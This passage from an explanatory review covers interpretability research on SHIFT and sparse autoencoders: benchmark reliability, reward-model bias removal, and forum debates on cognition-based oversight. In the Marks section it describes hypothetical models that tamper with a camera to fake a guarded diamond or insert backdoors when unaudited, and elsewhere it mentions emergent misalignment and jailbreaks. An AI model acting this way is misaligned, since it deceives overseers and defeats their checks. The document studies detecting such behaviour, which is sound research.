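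*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) dropped the language model judge from the next version of SCR. It instead trained a separate probe to predict the unintended label, such as gender, and ablated the features that contributed most to the probe's prediction. This is fast, and in the 2024 study scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. But it requires labels for the unintended signal, which SHIFT was meant to work without. SCR in this form measures whether a small set of features contains a concept, not whether a person could have found that concept by reading features.

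*SAEBench* applies the score to more than 200 SAEs, using eight pairs of classes, four from the biographies and four from the reviews. Its main results come from ablating 20 features. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on Gemma-2-2B, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than some other types. For most other types, the score got worse as the SAE grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs split one concept into many narrow features. If so, someone applying SHIFT with a large SAE would have to find more features to remove a concept.

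SCR scores on open SAEs are modest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured 0.174 for a Gemma Scope SAE when ablating 10 features, and 0.351, or about a third of the lost accuracy recovered, when ablating 500.

Chanin mainly found that the score itself is unreliable. He trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features, so he could check how well each SAE had recovered them. He also built a perfect SAE out of the true features. With 10 features ablated, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 features ablated, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On Gemma-2-2B, some scores fell as training went on. Chanin advises researchers to avoid SCR, though it remains in use, for instance in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026).

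These failures concern SCR as a way to rank SAEs. They make a good SCR score poor evidence for SHIFT, but they don't show that ablating well-chosen features fails to remove a bias. The 2024 study's stated aim was to measure progress in SAEs, not to beat other ways of removing a concept. The Amazon task would suit a comparison with word deletion, since no short list of words captures all of a reviewer's sentiment.

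### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) moved the ablation into training in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. While SHIFT edits a trained classifier and then, if necessary, retrains its last step, concept ablation fine-tuning removes unwanted directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn its task without them. The researchers choose these directions by interpreting candidates. As in SHIFT, they need no examples that separate intended from unintended behaviour.

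They tested this on three tasks. The hardest was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. Deleting a few words from the training data could hardly do the same, so this task is a much better test of the general idea than the biographies. The result is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular, because some of the directions came from principal component analysis.

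### Reward models

Marks and colleagues had suggested applying SHIFT to reward models, and in 2025 Hua wrote that he had not seen anyone try. A reward model scores a language model's responses during training, usually in imitation of human raters, so the language model learns to produce any irrelevant qualities that raise the score.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used SAE features to reduce reward models' preference for responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted and one plain, and looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They then set the top ten features to zero in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, without retraining them.

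| Test comparisons | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard: the wrong response has the better formatting | +7.3 points |
| Normal: both responses have the same formatting | −1.0 |
| Easy: the right response has the better formatting | −5.1 |

This is what one would expect from removing a shortcut that helps on easy comparisons but hurts accuracy on hard ones. The gain on hard comparisons is partial. The Skywork reward model's accuracy, for example, rose from 47.3 to 56.5 percent, where guessing would give 50.

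Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary because a simpler edit failed. They took the average difference between activations on formatted and plain responses and subtracted it at each layer. Overall accuracy fell from at least 66.5 percent to between 47.6 and 59.5 percent. But on Skywork, the edit raised hard accuracy to 81.5 percent and cut easy accuracy to 20.8 percent, which means the model had become biased toward plain text. The edit seems to have overcorrected, so a weaker subtraction might have worked better.

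*SteerRM* also doesn't resolve either of the earlier doubts about SHIFT. First, the researchers had to know about the bias to build the paired responses that isolate it. Second, formatting is close to a word-level signal. Most of the relevant features were in layers 1 to 3, and one of them is active on the asterisks that mark bold type. The main results don't include a comparison with stripping the Markdown before scoring, which would be the equivalent of deleting gendered words. In a smaller test on politeness, adding polite phrases to the wrong responses lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent, and the feature edit raised it to 66.0.

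*BiasReducer* (2026) targets signals closer to the ones Hua had in mind. It trains an SAE-like network on the differences between a reward model's activations for preferred and rejected responses, and assigns dimensions to length, sycophancy and confidence. The developers choose these attributes beforehand and train the dimensions to match, because a sparse decomposition alone doesn't determine what each dimension represents. The method therefore omits the step in SHIFT where a person discovers an unintended signal by reading features.

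Removing one known bias may also not be enough. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several correlated cues, and correcting for one can push a language model in training towards the others. Correcting for length is most likely to push it towards sycophancy and expressed confidence. The biographies contained only one unintended signal, so this problem could not have arisen in the original SHIFT experiment.

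## The argument on the Forum about what the result showed

Marks and colleagues described feature circuits as useful for downstream tasks in the abstract of their March 2024 paper, but there seems to have been no substantial discussion on the Alignment Forum that month. The discussion began on 18 April, when Marks (2024) made a much larger claim for SHIFT in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*. He called it the "strongest proof-of-concept yet" for using interpretability to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He explained in a footnote that he meant roughly this: if a lab were going to release a superintelligence in twelve months, and someone wanted to make the release safer with an interpretability method, he thought they should spend those months refining and scaling up SHIFT.

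### Judging a model by its computation

Most of the post tries to connect a profession classifier that relies on gender to the much larger problem of superintelligence. Marks starts from the fact that developers tend to train AI systems on something like human approval. This would give a strong reason to expect good models if only good models could earn the highest approval, but he describes two kinds of bad model that could earn it too. One does whatever looks good to the evaluator. If it had to guard a diamond in a vault, it might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen after a theft. The other behaves well only when it expects someone to catch bad behaviour, so it writes secure code when it expects a close audit and inserts backdoors at other times. Marks does not claim that anyone has seen either kind, but he considers the first plausible enough to pose a 5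 to 10 percent existential risk.

Most proposed remedies help people judge outputs, such as by having models debate each other or break their work into steps that a person can check. Marks made the pessimistic assumption that nobody can tell the good model from the bad one by its outputs. People would then have to judge models by their internal computation, which he called cognition-based oversight.

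To turn the idea into something researchers could work on, he posed a test problem, discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers (DBIC). It has three ingredients:

- D is the full task, meaning all the inputs with their correct labels.
- C₁ and C₂ are two classifiers. One roughly performs the intended task, and the other performs a different task that may be closely related.
- Dₐ is an ambiguous part of D, on which C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x.

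The goal is to work out which classifier, C₁ or C₂, is more accurate on D, using samples from Dₐ and the activations of both classifiers. The only restriction is that researchers may not use a labelled example on which C₁ and C₂ disagree, since this would reveal the answer. In the biographies experiment, Dₐ corresponds to the ambiguous set and D to the balanced one.

In relaxed DBIC, researchers may look at inputs from outside Dₐ but not at their labels, so they could read the biographies of male nurses without being told who is a nurse. In hard DBIC, they have no classification data from outside Dₐ. In both forms, they may use general text, such as the language model's training corpus. Marks preferred progress on the hard form because he wasn't sure that developers would have many of the tricky inputs.

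Marks presented SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of hard DBIC. Given two classifiers, a researcher would read the features each one relies on and choose the classifier with fewer "red flag" features, meaning features that look out of place for the task. The paper did not test this comparison, because its experiment had only one classifier. Marks considered the difference unimportant and expected that having no good classifier for reference made the job harder. He also noted that the experiment did not use the links between features. SHIFT's score is therefore evidence about SAE features and the ranking of their effects, but very little evidence about whether tracing whole circuits is worth the effort.

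### Where Marks expected SHIFT to fail

Marks called the experiments "a far cry" from the problems he cared about. One of these is eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In an example of the problem, two classifiers are built on a language model that knows more than any human. One labels statements by whether they are true, as far as the model can tell, and the other by whether smart humans would believe them. The two agree on "Paris is the capital of France" and on everything else that people can reliably judge.

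Marks expected the first steps of SHIFT to go mostly fine here if SAEs captured all the important computation, an assumption he thought unrealistic. But he expected the step of interpreting the features to "completely fail", because researchers identify a feature from the passages that activate it and the words it promotes, and a feature for "true" could look just like a feature for "true according to smart humans". He conceded that this method itself studies inputs and outputs, which cognition-based oversight was supposed to get away from. Telling the two features apart would be as hard as telling the two classifiers apart.

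A commenter suggested that some features, such as one for how smart the questioner is, would still reveal the bad classifier. Another participant replied that this was roughly the hope, but that it might be hard with the methods of the time to distinguish a feature for expert-level human intelligence from one for correctness.

Marks saw two ways forward. Researchers could try to understand a feature by its role in circuits, using a catalogue like the one from the paper's unsupervised pipeline, though he called that part of the work "pretty slapdash" and left open whether a catalogue would help. Or they could look for problems in which the features are easy to read and the behaviour is hard to judge, as in the biographies.

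Marks's best candidate was measurement tampering. In the vault example, the good classifier predicts whether the diamond is there and the bad one predicts whether the camera shows it. Their answers normally match, but the bad classifier's output always depends on the camera. Marks argued that if interpretability tools are useful at all, they should reveal whether an output depended on a representation of the camera. This is more promising than ELK, although a good classifier might also use the camera as evidence about the diamond, so finding a camera feature wouldn't prove that a classifier was the bad one. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research had already built a benchmark for measurement tampering, in the relaxed form. Marks wanted to see interpretability methods get the best results on it, and worried that if they couldn't, they would struggle elsewhere too.

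### The replies in 2024

The discussion was friendly and fairly small. About a year later, LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* page showed the post with 113 points and ten comments. The longest exchange was about the term "scalable oversight", which Marks had used in his title. A commenter who agreed with almost everything in the post objected that the term usually means getting better at judging what a model does in a particular case, and not whether it would behave badly in other cases that nobody is looking at. If it covered both, the commenter wrote, scalable oversight would be enough to solve the whole safety problem.

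Marks mostly agreed and edited the post, though he kept the title. He still thought the work would help with oversight in the usual sense. A classifier that detects measurement tampering could flag individual bad outputs, and reviewers could use suspicious features to decide where to look. If a model seemed to be processing information about one camera in an odd way, they could check how someone might have tampered with that camera.

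Another commenter questioned whether SHIFT really solved the hard form. The researchers had used the Pile both to train their SAEs and to interpret the features. The Pile presumably contains plenty of text about female professors and male nurses, and the commenter suspected that the features are readable because of such text. Marks's definition technically allows this, since general text isn't classification data. But if the commenter is right, SHIFT depends on unlabelled disambiguating data and is closer to the relaxed form.

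Marks replied that he strongly expected to be able to interpret the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone. A feature active on female pronouns would still be easy to notice. He admitted that nobody could then rule out that it was active only on pronouns referring to nurses, but he called this "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". That seems right for pronouns, but he allowed that such hypotheses might be a more serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviour, the cases the post is ultimately about.

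A commenter also suggested replacing the human reader with DivDis, a method that trains several classifiers on the same ambiguous data and pushes them to rely on different information. The commenter hoped it could sort the features into a gender group and a profession group. In the version described, though, someone picks the best classifier by testing all of them on validation data. That test can only tell the classifiers apart if the data separate gender from profession, and DBIC forbids such data, so a person would still have to decide which group was the right one.

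### How others used the paper in 2024

In a May 2024 Forum post, a critic faulted Anthropic's latest SAE paper for relying on selected examples and not comparing its method with existing ways of changing a model's behaviour. The critic cited Sparse Feature Circuits as a counterexample, a proof of concept that SAEs could help with some tasks of practical interest. This praise was limited, since the critic also argued that interpretability must be competitive in practice to help with safety.

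Neel Nanda (2024), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was more positive in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. He called the paper "a great initial attempt at circuit analysis with SAEs", though he found its gradient calculations convoluted. The reduction in gender bias excited him most because it felt "like the start of a real-world application of SAEs". He added that if SAEs were as useful as researchers believed, they should beat existing methods in a fair comparison on at least some real tasks. The gender experiment had not yet had such a comparison, because nobody had published the word-deletion result.

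One group on LessWrong worked on the circuits but not on SHIFT. They replicated the discovery algorithm when it was new, fixed some bugs, and tried to explain how the small language model GPT-2 made particular predictions. They failed, and concluded that ordinary SAEs, each of which approximates one place in the model, can't be combined into a full explanation. They thought researchers would probably need approximations that span several layers.

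### The negative results of March 2025

Nanda was involved in two projects that tested SAEs in this way. He co-authored the first, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind, and supervised the researchers on the second through a mentoring programme.

The DeepMind team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals like detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. The team chose to test them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some probes used all the activations at a layer of Gemma 2 9B, while others used only a few SAE features. The team expected the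 sparse probes to do better on the new data, because a probe with few inputs is less able to pick up accidental patterns.

They found the opposite. The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new data. Probes using five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on data like the training set but got worse on the new data. The best single feature also did worse than the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

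SAEs did help in one way. While examining the sparse probes, the team noticed that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences. They noted that this slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting. They thought they could have found the formatting differences without SAEs, given more time.

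Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. They asked how much adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They made the task difficult by giving the probes as few as two examples, making one class rare, flipping up to half of the labels, or changing the kind of text in the test set. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage under any of these conditions, and newer types of SAE were not significantly better than older ones.

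Kantamneni and Engels described how some promising results weakened under closer comparison. When they combined each feature's activity across all tokens of a text, the share of comparisons that SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. When they gave the ordinary probes a way to combine tokens too, the share fell to 8.7 percent. They also used SAE features to find that AI-written texts in one dataset more often ended with a full stop and human ones with a space. At Nanda's suggestion, they tried a simple check with an ordinary probe and found the same pattern. They still thought SAEs made such problems considerably easier to spot, and that the simpler check might miss a pattern that was only the second or third most important.

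The DeepMind researchers decided to put SAE research aside for the time being and work on other things, such as comparing related models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They based this partly on the harmful-intent result, but other groups had also reported negative results on steering models and making them forget things, and the few clear successes seemed niche or contrived. The researchers thought the field had "somewhat" overinvested in SAEs, but expected them to remain useful in some situations, particularly for exploring puzzling model failures.

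### The exchange with Marks

Marks replied on X and copied the exchange into the comments on LessWrong. He was grateful for the experiments but disagreed about what they had tested. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better. In his view, the sparse probes tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts. He thought the arguments for that claim were fairly weak, and that it was not really a claim about SAEs. He said a fair test of an application he believed in would have a person decide which features to keep or remove, as in SHIFT.

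He was right that this is a different use of features. In both probing projects, an algorithm chose the features by how well they separated the training examples. In SHIFT, a person rejects features that are irrelevant to the task, even though they separate the training examples very well. The negative results therefore don't show that SHIFT would fail.

Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair for a different reason. A model's representation of harmful intent might only partly match the benchmark's definition. An SAE that captured that representation would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though it described the model better. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs could predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse a request.

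A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so doing worse than a linear probe at it counts against SAEs whatever the reason. The team member took the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, and added that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". This last argument is harder for Marks to answer because it doesn't depend on any single experiment being a fair test.

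He replied that the DeepMind result should make people less optimistic about interpretability in general, and that singling out SAEs is a mistake. When a simple method matches an SAE, he wrote, researchers learn that the task was easier than they thought, so the SAE's success proves less. They also learn that interpretability beats simple methods on fewer tasks than they thought, which counts against the whole field. He classed ordinary linear probing as a non-interpretability method as long as the researcher only wants its predictions.

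Marks applied the same reasoning to his own work. He listed word deletion among the results that had changed his mind, since it made him less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder task. In an earlier reply to Hua, he had said that SHIFT might have worked on the biographies only because ablating those features amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail where word deletion fails. He saw "very weak evidence" against this in the results without embedding features, but thought only further experiments could settle it.

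But he maintained that word deletion left the conceptual argument intact. He put only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value in discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He thought more of it lay in overseeing a model's computation when no data isolate the part that matters. He was impressed that, in the biographies experiment, someone who knows about the gender signal can remove it without labels for gender. He knew of only one other technique that could work under these conditions, the concept bottleneck. But word deletion also works under them, at least on this dataset, so the argument needs an example in which no list of words captures the unintended signal.

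A commenter then asked whether the problem would come up in practice. Interpretability takes a lot of work, and the commenter expected that the same effort put into creating data could produce disambiguating examples. This is plainly true for gender, since anyone can collect biographies of male nurses. The objection is weaker for ELK, where humans can't label the statements on which truth and human belief differ. But Marks also expected that nobody would be able to read the features in ELK. His case therefore depends on problems between these two, where disambiguating data are very hard to get but the telltale features are still easy to recognise. He proposed measurement tampering as an example, but the biographies experiment can't show whether it is one.

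The two sides were closer on what SAEs are. A DeepMind researcher described them as a tool for a first look at a model, similar to clustering, and doubted that they find the "true" directions a model uses. The researcher thought a method trained on labels would probably work better once there is a hypothesis to test. Marks agreed and said he had always treated SAEs this way. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's computation had good reason to be disappointed.

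### SAEs in 2026

By June 2026, researchers at Anthropic were describing SAEs as a "valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour in its models. They typically start from a transcript in which a model does something concerning and look for important features active in it, such as features for distress or the model's awareness that someone is testing it. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arises. This is close to the exploratory use that the DeepMind team had expected to continue.

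The work is still awkward because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the model's safety report, the team compared contrasting prompts to narrow down the relevant features. A newer experiment trains the SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE related to digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the SAE trained on averages related to wrong answers to number puzzles.

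Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features to be the more complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. The averaged features were less accurate for identifying the right turn out of ten, at 74 percent compared with 95 percent for the other set. These results are preliminary, and both scores compare one kind of SAE with another.

OpenAI has also used SAEs to investigate unwanted behaviour. Its researchers first compared two related models and examined the features whose activity differed most, but those features may not cause the behaviour. They therefore turned to attribution, which, much like the first step of SHIFT, selects features likely to have a causal effect.
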